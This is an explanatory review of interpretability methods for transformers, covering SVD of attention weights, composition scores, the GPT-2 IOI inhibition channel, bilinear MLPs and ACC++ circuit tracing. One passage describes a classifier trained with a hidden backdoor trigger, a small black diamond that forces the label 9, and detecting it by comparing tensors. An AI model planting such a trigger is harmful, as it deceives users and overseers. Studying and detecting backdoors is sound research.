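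Another experiment used prompts that placed nine objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question about which box held one of them. A model can find the box from the object's position in the list or from its identity. The subspace for position usually needed 2 or 3 components, and the subspace for identity needed 9 or 10. Swapping the coordinates in both subspaces moved most of the attention to another box, whereas doing the same in random subspaces of equal size had a negligible effect. Since attention scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also divide each score into parts due to position and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. If the two subspaces overlap, this division attributes their shared contribution to whichever is removed first.

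### Weighting the weights by the activations

One decomposition can take into account both a matrix's weights and how much its inputs vary in each direction. For an input x with covariance C, replacing the matrix W by an approximation Ŵ changes the variable part of the output by an average squared amount of

‖(W − Ŵ) C^(1/2)‖² in the Frobenius norm

where C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation of a given rank comes from the first components of W C^(1/2), not those of W.

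A matrix with two inputs shows how much this can matter. Let

W = diag(10, 1) and C = diag(0.01, 4)

The singular values of W put the first direction far ahead. But the inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along it, compared with 2 along the second, so

W C^(1/2) = diag(10 × 0.1, 1 × 2) = diag(1, 2)

and the order is reversed. Dropping the first direction loses an output variance of 1, while dropping the second loses 4. PCA of the inputs would also put the second direction first here, but it ignores W and would do the same if W were diag(100, 1), when the weighted values would be 10 and 2.

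Researchers who compress language models use this approach to preserve a layer's outputs on real text. *CARE* (2026) measures the error in those outputs on a small set of recorded inputs, instead of the error in the matrix. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) proves that cutting the smallest singular values of WS is optimal for this purpose, where S is any matrix with SSᵀ = C. Its C is the sum of xxᵀ without the mean subtracted from x, so a large mean contributes to C along with the variation around it. Massive activations distort this weighting less than they distort PCA of the residual stream, because normalisation gives all token vectors similar lengths before they enter a head.

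The weighting can also depend on the behaviour under study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) scales each head's OV matrix by the principal axes of its inputs to compare what different heads read and write. Restricting the comparison to tokens where a particular part of the QK computation matters shows whether the heads move similar information in that situation.

A QK matrix has tokens on both sides, so the full version would decompose C_x^(1/2) W C_y^(1/2), with one covariance for destination tokens and one for source tokens. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use a simpler method that keeps the singular vectors of the QK matrix and only changes their order. They give component k the score

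sₖ × √(variance of x · uₖ × variance of y · vₖ)

where the variances are taken over the tokens of each text and averaged over a sample of texts. They then keep the highest-scoring components until these hold a chosen share of the head's total score.

They compared this with ranking by singular value alone in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on questions about news articles. They measured F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The full model scored 70.8. After they removed components accounting for 30 per cent of the total score from the heads in layers 4 to 7, it scored 59.8. Ranking by singular value kept about ten more components per head, but the model scored only 20.7. In a vision transformer, the advantage was much smaller, at most 0.74 percentage points of accuracy.

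The source-side variance belongs in Sanyal and colleagues' score, because softmax cancels any amount added equally to all attention scores. The destination-side variance is harder to justify. If every destination token has the same large projection onto uₖ, their score is close to zero, even when the component adds much more to some source tokens' attention scores than to others' for every destination. The first component of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, which raises the attention score of the first token in the text, may be an example. Using the mean square of x · uₖ instead of its variance would avoid this problem.

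### The participation ratio of a head

Singular values of activations can also be used to compare whole heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, records a head's output before W_O at one position in each of N prompts and takes the SVD of the resulting matrix, without centring it. With singular values σᵢ, the formula is

pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Other papers usually call this quantity the effective rank and reserve "participation ratio" for 1/Σ pᵢ². Xu's ratio is 1 for a head that gives the same output on every prompt and 20 for a head whose outputs spread equally over 20 directions. Xu ranks heads by summing the ratio minus 1 over the saved checkpoints, weighted by the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens, so heads with varied outputs for much of training rank highest.

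Xu tested seven model configurations, from 51 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion at a time. The smallest model learned to repeat a code word given earlier in a story. In one training run, the ratio for four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. The heads' outputs hardly depended on the prompt before the rise, but afterwards the heads attended to the code word and their outputs varied with it.

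The larger models were tested on induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions before and after setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero, and after doing the same to an equal number of other heads in the same layers.

| Model | Basis for choosing heads | Heads | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51M, one run | participation ratio | 4 | 84.3 | 15.1 | 84.7 |
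| GPT-2 type, 124M | participation ratio | 6 | 16.1 | 0.85 | 10.6 |
| Pythia-410M | participation ratio | 6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | not given |
| Pythia-410M | attention pattern | 11 | 3.7 | 0.0 | not given |
| Pythia-1B | attention pattern | 3 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
| OLMo-1B | attention pattern | 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | attention pattern | 4 | 4.80 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Ranking heads by the ratio identifies important ones in the two smallest models, but the results for the largest three don't test this ranking. In those three, the highest-ranked heads were general-purpose ones in the first two layers, so Xu instead chose heads that attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Only 3 of the 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M were among the top 30 by the ratio. Some accuracies are also very low to begin with. OLMo-1B's is 1 per cent, or about 20 correct predictions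 in 2,000.

The ratio missed important heads even in the smallest model. In a second training run, it pointed to four heads in the last two layers, and removing them reduced accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. Removing the four first-layer heads from the earlier run reduced accuracy to 25 per cent, although their ratios did not stand out in this run.

The ratio also depends on the arbitrary scaling of the 64 numbers before W_O. If a head's outputs spread equally over two coordinates, the ratio is 2. Tripling one coordinate in W_V and dividing the matching column of W_O by 3 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the shares become 0.9 and 0.1 and the ratio falls to 1.38. Computing the ratio after W_O would remove this dependence.

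### Variance and use

Training itself can give two equally useful features very different amounts of variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two properties of its 32 binary inputs, with one output for each property. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

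In the last hidden layer, the easy property nevertheless accounted for much more of the variance. The first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property. The hard property appeared almost entirely in later components, so a researcher who looked only at the first two would conclude that the network computed a single simple property. The output layer can compensate for a weakly represented feature with larger weights, as W did in the two-input example when it gave the first direction a weight of 100.

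Learning order explains part of the gap, since training the hard property first narrowed it, but the easy property still took up more variance. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, where features that appear earlier in the model's output tend to take up more variance. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that a network can compute a complex feature in many ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. These findings don't provide a standard correction, because Lampinen and colleagues also found combinations of task, architecture and optimiser that reversed the bias.

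In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue more broadly that methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders, when applied to one layer's activations in isolation, tend to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Activations inherit patterns from the data, including patterns that later layers may not use. For example, if a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, its activations alone don't show whether the model uses "red" and "square" separately or "red square" as a unit. The objection doesn't apply to methods that also use information from the rest of the network, such as PCA of activations and gradients together.

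Several readers replied that a researcher can test a direction after finding it, by changing the activation along it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Lee and colleagues' exchanges of key coordinates are such tests. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that a test like this gives some evidence of a causal role, but say it can't distinguish the model's own feature from a direction merely close to it. They add that if identifying the features requires the later computation, decomposing the activations alone is not enough. They also concede that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may".

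The reply is enough for a researcher who uses PCA to suggest candidates, provided that the test is sound. Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can change the output as intended even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, which is always 0. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from an input with activation (−1, 0) into one with activation (1, 0), gives

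(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never has on real inputs, and the output changes. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the concept to the output, although the model never uses it that way.

With W = diag(0, 1) and input covariance C = diag(1, 0), PCA would select the first coordinate, and patching along it would correctly have no effect. The risk of a misleading result is greater when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most, because that search would select the second coordinate, along which real inputs don't vary. The covariance-weighted matrix W C^(1/2) is a useful check. It is zero in this example, so none of the variation on real inputs reaches the output.

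## Can circuits be found from the weight matrices alone?

Researchers usually find circuits by running a model on many prompts and patching its activations. Some of this work can be done by multiplying weight matrices instead, because attention heads communicate only by adding vectors to the residual stream and applying matrices to it. If one head writes along a direction that a later head reads, the product of their matrices is unusually large. Algebraic circuit discovery searches for such products. In GPT-2 small, it has recovered much of the circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but the search started from a component whose role was already known from experiments.

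### Expanding a transformer into paths

Elhage and colleagues developed the algebra on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, W_U the unembedding matrix, and tᵢ a vector with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. A model without any layers has the logits W_U W_E tᵢ. One layer of attention adds a term for each head h and each source token j:

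logits = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ a_h(j) W_U W_OV W_E tⱼ

Here a_h(j) is the attention weight that head h gives to token j, and W_OV is that head's OV matrix. The formula omits normalisation and biases. Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The direct path can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A path through a head involves the source token, the destination token and the predicted token. The attention weight depends on the first two, while the OV matrix links the source token to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

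In a two-layer model, the input to each second-layer head is the sum of the token's starting vector and the first layer's outputs. With 12 heads per layer, multiplying out gives 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Elhage and colleagues call a path through two heads a virtual attention head, and it contains the product of the two heads' OV matrices. The attention scores of a second-layer head expand in the same way, with 13 possible contributions on the destination side and 13 on the source side.

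The number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. Even a single OV matrix, expanded to map tokens to tokens, has about 2.5 billion entries. We therefore need a way to estimate, with little compute, which connections between heads matter.

### The composition score

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, depending on which of the later head's inputs it changes.

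| Type | What the earlier head changes | Matrix M of the later head | Example from GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | the later head's queries | W_QKᵀ | inhibition head to name mover |
| Key composition | the later head's keys | W_QK | previous-token head to induction head |
| Value composition | what the later head copies | W_OV | duplicate-token head to inhibition head |

If W is the OV matrix of the earlier head and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

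‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

The score is zero if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1. For two heads with random orientations in 768 dimensions, the average squared score is 1/768, so a typical score is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value expected for random matrices, and most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored below that value.

The main exception was key composition between a first-layer head and several induction heads. The first-layer head attends to the previous token, so it copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next one. An induction head compares the current token with this copied information, so it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

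Elhage and colleagues later corrected the diagram of these scores. Their software had reordered the matrices to save computation, which preserves the non-zero eigenvalues of a product but not its Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows other connections, including two induction heads that read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

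In GPT-2 small, the score is much less useful. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) calculated it for pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues improved the score by replacing the earlier head's OV matrix with one component of its SVD, sₖuₖvₖᵀ. The head writes this component along uₖ. Multiplying by M gives

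M (sₖuₖvₖᵀ) = sₖ (Muₖ) vₖᵀ

Because vₖ has length 1, the Frobenius norm of this product is sₖ|Muₖ|. The norm of the component itself is sₖ, so the singular value cancels:

scoreₖ = sₖ|Muₖ| / (‖M‖ sₖ) = |Muₖ| / ‖M‖

The score therefore depends on how well the write direction uₖ aligns with the directions that the later head reads, and not on how strongly the earlier head writes. The later head's own singular values don't cancel. If M has singular values tⱼ and reads along the directions rⱼ, then

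scoreₖ² = Σ tⱼ² (rⱼ · uₖ)² / Σ tⱼ²

so alignment with a strongly read direction counts for more. If we also reduce the later head to a single component, its singular value cancels too, and the score is just the absolute cosine between a write direction and a read direction.

The same algebra explains why the score for whole heads is noisy. The vₖ are perpendicular to each other, so the squared norms of the products add up, and

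(score of the whole head)² = Σ sₖ² scoreₖ² / Σ sₖ²

The whole head's squared score is an average over its components, weighted by their squared singular values. A single well-aligned component hardly changes this average, especially if its singular value is small.

Suppose two heads each have 64 equal singular values, and one write direction of the earlier head coincides with one read direction of the later head, while the remaining directions are randomly oriented. The whole head scores about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 for unrelated heads. The matching component scores 0.125, while the other 63 components typically score 0.036.

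Because the singular value cancels out of the score, a component can score highest even if its singular value is so small that it writes almost nothing. The read direction vₖ also cancels, so the score doesn't show which tokens make the head write along uₖ. A high score identifies a possible connection, and researchers still have to test whether the model uses it.

### The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small

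Merullo and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads detect the repetition of "John". Inhibition heads use this to make the name-mover heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" instead.

Components have names such as 8.6.2, for layer 8, head 6, component 2. The numbering starts from zero, so 8.6.2 has the third-largest singular value in its head. Its composition score with the name mover head 9.9 was 5 standard deviations above the average for the components of its head. If the 64 scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) each had one dominant component too.

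Value composition gave a similar result. Two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in their scores with the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, the two components' write directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

Key composition didn't produce such a channel. No component of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out when scored with the induction head 5.5, although key composition was the clearest connection in the two-layer model. This is probably because the previous-token head needs many dimensions to convey which of some 50,000 tokens came before, while the inhibition signal in IOI only has to distinguish two names. Scoring components separately helps find narrow channels, but it can miss a connection that is spread evenly over a head.

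Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses the channels in its weights by setting the singular values of individual components to zero, which deletes them. They measured an inhibition score, the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring component of a single head usually reduced this score by 7–14 per cent, but in head 7.3 it had little effect. Larger drops would be surprising, since the other inhibition heads still work after each deletion.

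In a second experiment, Merullo and colleagues compared alignment and singular value more directly by keeping only one component of each inhibition head. The unmodified model's average inhibition score was about 0.7. It fell to 0.3 when they kept the component with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. For this task, alignment with the name mover is therefore a much better guide than singular value, as it was for the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained.

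### What the channel carries

A rank-one component always writes along the same line, so one number describes its output. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the write direction of component 8.10.1 and observed where head 9.9 attended. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first or the second name in the prompt, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement also removed everything head 8.10 would have copied from the prompt, so the direction carries the position of a name and not the name itself. Random heads and components with other functions did not have this effect.

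Makelov and colleagues had shown that patching a direction can be misleading, so Merullo and colleagues also measured how the inhibition channel affects the model's answers. Patching the channel between two similar prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the correct name's lead in logits and changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases. On these two measures, a baseline from Makelov's group scored −8 and 0 per cent, while a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5 and 45.1 per cent. The channel comes close to the optimised direction even though it was not chosen to maximise the change in output.

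The same heads are active on ordinary text, mainly in lists. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. With more than two objects, one component could direct the name mover only to the first or last object. Combining one component from each of three inhibition heads gave a three-dimensional space in which different regions corresponded to different positions in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

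The researchers then set the three components to a point in the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight, it rose to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This is evidence that the space controls which object the model retrieves. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the point, so the result doesn't mean that the model became better at working out which object was missing.

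### How much of the circuit do the weights reveal?

Starting from component 7.9.6, Merullo and colleagues calculated which earlier heads write to it and which later heads read from it. Most of the heads in the IOI circuit stood out in these scores but were hard to distinguish in the scores for whole heads. This step needed no prompts. But they started from a component of a head already known to be an inhibition head, and they judged by eye which heads stood out. Without a threshold or a count of false alarms, we can't tell how well the search would work on an unknown circuit.

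They also looked for unknown connections to the name mover 9.9 and found four heads with high-scoring components. Component 8.3.0 scored highest of all, above the inhibition heads, but deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. If the model uses this connection at all, it must use it for something other than inhibition.

Finding out what the component does required running the model. Head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly continue the text. For instance, it should attend to "pork" after "I see the pork. I am eating", but not if the last word is "drinking". In a test with 84 pairs of suitable and unsuitable nouns, it gave about 35 per cent of its attention to the suitable nouns and 5 per cent to the others. Adding a large multiple of the component's write direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's average attention to the same words only from 9 to 12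 per cent, and the effect varied between examples. The connection found in the weights was worth studying, but its role remains uncertain.

The method is also harder to apply to newer models that use rotary position encoding. In these models the QK matrix changes with the distance between tokens, so Merullo and colleagues could not calculate clean query and key composition scores. In Pythia-160M, they instead used patching to find an inhibition head, then found that a single component carried most of its signal.

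### Why eigenvalues matter for copying

Composition scores measure how much passes from one head to another, but not whether it arrives with the same sign. Eigenvalues provide this information. A single component suvᵀ has one non-zero eigenvalue at most:

λ = s (u · v)

The sign of a single component's eigenvalue shows whether the component copies a direction or cancels it. The singular value s can't show this because it is never negative. In a whole matrix, the eigenvalues also depend on how each component's write direction overlaps with the other components' read directions.

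Elhage and colleagues used this property to check their account of induction heads. If the account is right, the OV matrix should copy tokens, and the key-composition path should match tokens with earlier copies of themselves. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues when expanded to map tokens to tokens. All the induction heads in their two-layer model met both conditions. This evidence is separate from the composition score, because a large product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues. Heads with large negative eigenvalues that mainly attend to the current token may instead delete information from the residual stream.

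Eigenvalues also determine what happens when a matrix is applied repeatedly. The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) both have singular values 1 and 1, so no calculation based on singular values alone can distinguish them. But squaring the first leaves it unchanged, while squaring the second gives diag(1, 1), which is not a multiple of the original.

Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, searched for heads whose OV matrix W nearly reproduces itself when squared, so that W² ≈ αW for some number α. Since W = W_O W_V, we have

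W² = W_O (W_V W_O) W_V

Let W = W_O W_V, where W_O and W_V have full rank. Then W² = αW exactly when W_V W_O is α times the identity matrix. In that case, every non-zero eigenvalue of W equals α, whatever the singular values of W are.

Feng and Li used the squared cosine between W² and W to measure how closely they match, treating each matrix as one long vector. They tested 15,936 heads in six models with 2.8 billion to 235 billion parameters, and 4 to 8 per cent of the heads in each model scored at least 0.9. When they instead combined each head's output matrix with the value matrix of another head in the same layer, no combination reached 0.9, and the median score was about 0.0001.

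A second control shows that singular values contribute little to this property. For 7,304 heads in nine models, Feng and Li kept the singular values, the subspaces that each head reads from and writes to, and the angles between these subspaces, but scrambled how the matrix maps one subspace to the other. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001.

In the three largest models, 69 to 76 per cent of the high-scoring heads had a negative α, so a second application of W reverses the output of the first, and these heads are not simply copying. When Feng and Li applied W again to the recorded outputs of high-scoring heads, the direction stayed largely the same. They make no claim about behaviour, however, and a head acts only once in each forward pass, so W² does not correspond to any path in the expansion of the model.

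In models with grouped-query attention, the property extends to pairs of heads. If heads i and j share the value matrix W_V, and head j satisfies the condition exactly, the product of their OV matrices is

Wᵢ Wⱼ = W_O,ᵢ (W_V W_O,ⱼ) W_V = αⱼ Wᵢ

Feng and Li confirmed that this holds approximately for 1,458 pairs of heads in seven models. The heads in each pair run in parallel in the same layer, so this product isn't a path through the model either.

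### Where the algebra stops

Path expansion is exact only if we hold the attention weights fixed, because softmax makes them depend on the whole text. A product of weight matrices can show that one head can change another head's attention scores, but not whether the change would affect attention on a given prompt.

Normalisation causes a smaller problem because its divisor also differs between layers. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

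MLP layers are the biggest obstacle, because they apply a non-linear function to each neuron. We can multiply matrices up to a neuron's input and again from its output onwards, but not across the neuron. MLPs contain about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues expected that less than a third of the parameters could be understood without understanding the MLPs, since many attention heads also interact with MLPs. A composition score between two heads leaves out every path between them that passes through an MLP.

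### Bilinear MLPs

One way around this obstacle is to train models with a different kind of MLP. Many current models use gated layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input together after applying a non-linear function to one of them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study layers that leave out the non-linear function. Neuron a then has the value

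(wₐ · x)(vₐ · x)

where wₐ and vₐ are learned vectors. If the neuron writes along an output direction of interest with strength pₐ, the layer's total output along that direction is

xᵀQx, with Q = Σ pₐ wₐvₐᵀ

The matrices Q for the different output directions together form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table with one axis for outputs and two for inputs. This tensor describes the layer completely.

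The same x appears on both sides of Q, so we can replace Q by the average of Q and its transpose without changing the output. This makes the matrix symmetric, with real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ, and the output becomes

λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes separately. For example, a single neuron that computes x₁x₂ gives a symmetric matrix with the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the expansion is

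x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

One eigenvector raises the output when the inputs have the same sign, and the other lowers it when their signs differ. The SVD would be less useful here because both singular values are ½, so the singular vectors are not unique. The singular values also lack the signs that distinguish the two effects.

Researchers with no output direction in mind can still use SVD by flattening the tensor into a matrix with one row per output dimension and one column per pair of inputs. Each component links an output direction to a matrix of weights on input pairs, which they can then decompose into eigenvectors.

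Pearce and colleagues tried the method on small image classifiers. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, the two leading positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke at different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit left accuracy within 0.01 per cent of the original. The leading eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

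A stricter test used a classifier with a known rule: answer "true" if an image resembles a hidden target image or its negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target. A single eigenvector is sufficient because its dot product with the image is squared, so strong positive and strong negative matches both give a high value.

Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not". They took the input and output features from sparse dictionary learning, which needs recorded activations, so only the connections between the features came from the weights. Bilinear layers reached the same loss as ordinary gated layers for equal training time, and a slightly worse loss for equal data. The main limitation is that the method doesn't apply to models already trained with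 other activation functions.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to attention by replacing softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. A whole transformer of this kind is a polynomial in its inputs, so one large tensor can represent it. They compare two models by the cosine between their tensors, which they compute layer by layer without writing the tensors out. The cosine is 1 only if the models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

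This comparison can detect changes that don't show up on ordinary test data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to label any image containing a small black diamond as the digit 9. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change, but comparing the tensors did, and also linked it to the digit 9. Values below 1 are harder to interpret because the measure weights inputs as if they were normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, which real token vectors are not.

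### Starting from known directions

SVD and eigendecomposition get their directions from the trained matrix. If the task is simple enough, researchers can instead derive the directions a solution might use and measure how much of each the weights contain. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention-only models trained on artificial sequences. Each basis matrix in the method performs one simple action, such as matching a position with the one before it, or matching the current token with a token that an earlier head has copied.

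They prove that weights that start as combinations of these matrices stay that way throughout training. The proof assumes, among other things, perpendicular embeddings and fixed OV matrices. It doesn't guarantee that weights starting outside the subspace spanned by these matrices will move towards it, but such weights did so in their experiments.

For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the subspace has only 28 dimensions. Training on repeated pairs of tokens mostly used four of these dimensions. Three form an induction head, in which the first layer attends to the previous token, the second layer matches the current token with what the first layer copied, and the output matrix reads the retrieved token. The fourth stores memorised pairs, so the model can answer some prompts without using the context. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four dimensions, the model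 learned in much the same way.

They then trained deeper models on two-hop induction, where the model has to find what followed the current token and then what followed that token. They projected the trained weights onto the subspace and removed the dimensions that did not affect performance. The remaining dimensions showed which token each head attended to and what it compared. This method lists the candidates from the weights but has to run the model to choose among them. It also requires a complete list of useful actions in advance, which nobody has for ordinary text.

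The circuits contained more than the task required. Some of the extra directions slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that only keeps or removes whole heads would not separate these from the directions the task requires.

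## What does one run of the model add to circuit tracing?

Multiplying weight matrices shows which attention heads could communicate, but not whether they do on a particular prompt. For example, a head may write along a direction that a later head reads, but only when a name has occurred before. Running the model once on a prompt (a forward pass) shows whether the heads communicate there, because it gives the vector that each part of the model wrote into each token's residual stream.

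Let o be the vector that an earlier part of the model wrote into the destination token, and y the vector of the source token. Through component k of a head's QK matrix, that part contributes

(o · uₖ) sₖ (vₖ · y)

to the attention score. The weights fix uₖ, sₖ and vₖ, while o and y depend on the prompt. Normalisation and biases aside, adding up this product over all earlier parts and all components gives the whole score.

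The sum has too many terms to read as a circuit. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that most earlier heads write something into the subspaces that a later head reads. Patching can show which of these contributions matter, but it takes many runs and usually needs a second set of prompts for comparison. It can also mislead when other heads compensate for the change.

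### Separating signal from noise

Franco and Crovella reduced the number of terms by keeping only a few components of the later head's QK matrix for each pair of tokens. They computed all 64 contributions to the attention score and treated the largest set that adds up to zero or less as noise. For example, if the contributions are 5, 3, 1, −2 and −3, all five add up to 4 but the last four add up to −1, so only the 5 counts as signal. In GPT-2 small, this rule usually kept 20 components or fewer, and often only two or three. These counts can be misleadingly low because the rule can discard positive contributions that negative ones cancel.

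The rule kept different components for different prompts. Merullo and colleagues computed their composition scores from the weights alone and picked one or two components by hand.

To find which earlier heads supplied the signal, Franco and Crovella took each head's output o at the destination token and computed

Σ √sₖ (uₖ · o), summed over the components kept

They did the same with vₖ at the source token. The square root divides each component's strength equally between the two tokens. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the sum is meaningful only after the signs are fixed, for example by making both tokens' projections positive. This is always possible for the components kept, because their contributions are positive.

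On 256 IOI prompts, the method generally picked out a small set of earlier heads for a given later head, including heads already known to work with it. The connections it found generally affected how well the model did the task. But the method covered only attention heads, not MLP layers, and it skipped cases where a head attended to the first token or gave no single token more than half of its attention.

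### Attention-causal communication

A year later, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turned this procedure into a precisely defined problem called attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier parts of the model and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those parts had not written into that subspace.

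Franco and Crovella replaced the raw score with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the others. Their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the solution in two steps. The first step finds the smallest set of components whose contributions add up to the total relative attention, and these components give the subspace. The second step divides the relative attention among the earlier parts of the model and finds the smallest set of parts that accounts for the total.

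ACC also covered attention sinks, which the 2024 study had left out. On IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella found signals that control the sinks. These signals were in the source token in GPT-2 and in the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

Two features of ACC made its circuits larger than necessary. Its relative attention weights all competing tokens equally, unlike softmax. ACC also chooses directions separately from parts, so each part's signal covers the whole subspace even if only one direction matters for that part.

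### The ACC++ algorithm

Franco and colleagues changed both features in ACC++, the method of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). It considers each combination of a part and a direction separately, and it uses the softmax itself instead of a linear substitute. The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Choose a head, a destination token and a source token that receives much of the head's attention.
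2. Write the destination token's residual stream as the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
3. Project each of these vectors onto each left singular vector uₖ of the head's QK matrix. Each pair of a part and a singular vector gives one candidate signal.
4. Compute how much each candidate adds to the score of every source token, and estimate its effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients.
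5. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate, recompute the attention, and repeat until the attention on the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
6. Do the same for the source side with the right singular vectors vₖ, removing each candidate from all source tokens at once.
7. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that supplied signals, until there are no more heads to trace.

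The trace starts from the parts that directly affect the logit of the model's answer. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 parts before it (the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLP layers), so step 3 gives 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates.

Integrated gradients is a general method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Let C_ij be the amount that candidate i adds to the score of source token j, after division by the square root of the head's dimension. ACC++ multiplies all scores by a number t that rises from 0 to 1, so the attention weights pⱼ(t) change from equal shares to their actual values. The estimate for candidate i and chosen token s is

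IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) (C_is − Σⱼ C_ij pⱼ(t)) dt

The term in brackets is the amount the candidate adds to the chosen token's score minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores. A candidate that raises every score equally therefore gets an estimate of zero. If the head can attend to m tokens, the estimates for all candidates add up to the attention on the chosen token minus 1/m.

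A toy example with three source tokens and two candidates shows how this differs from relative attention. The chosen token is A.

| Candidate | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Relative attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.48 |

Token A receives 0.81 of the attention, and B is its only serious competitor. Candidate 1 has the higher relative attention but doesn't help separate A from B. Removing candidate 1 lowers the attention on A only to 0.69, while removing candidate 2 lowers it to just under 0.50. With a threshold of 0.50, ACC++ removes candidate 2 and stops. Under the earlier rule, both candidates are needed to reach the total relative attention of 3.5.

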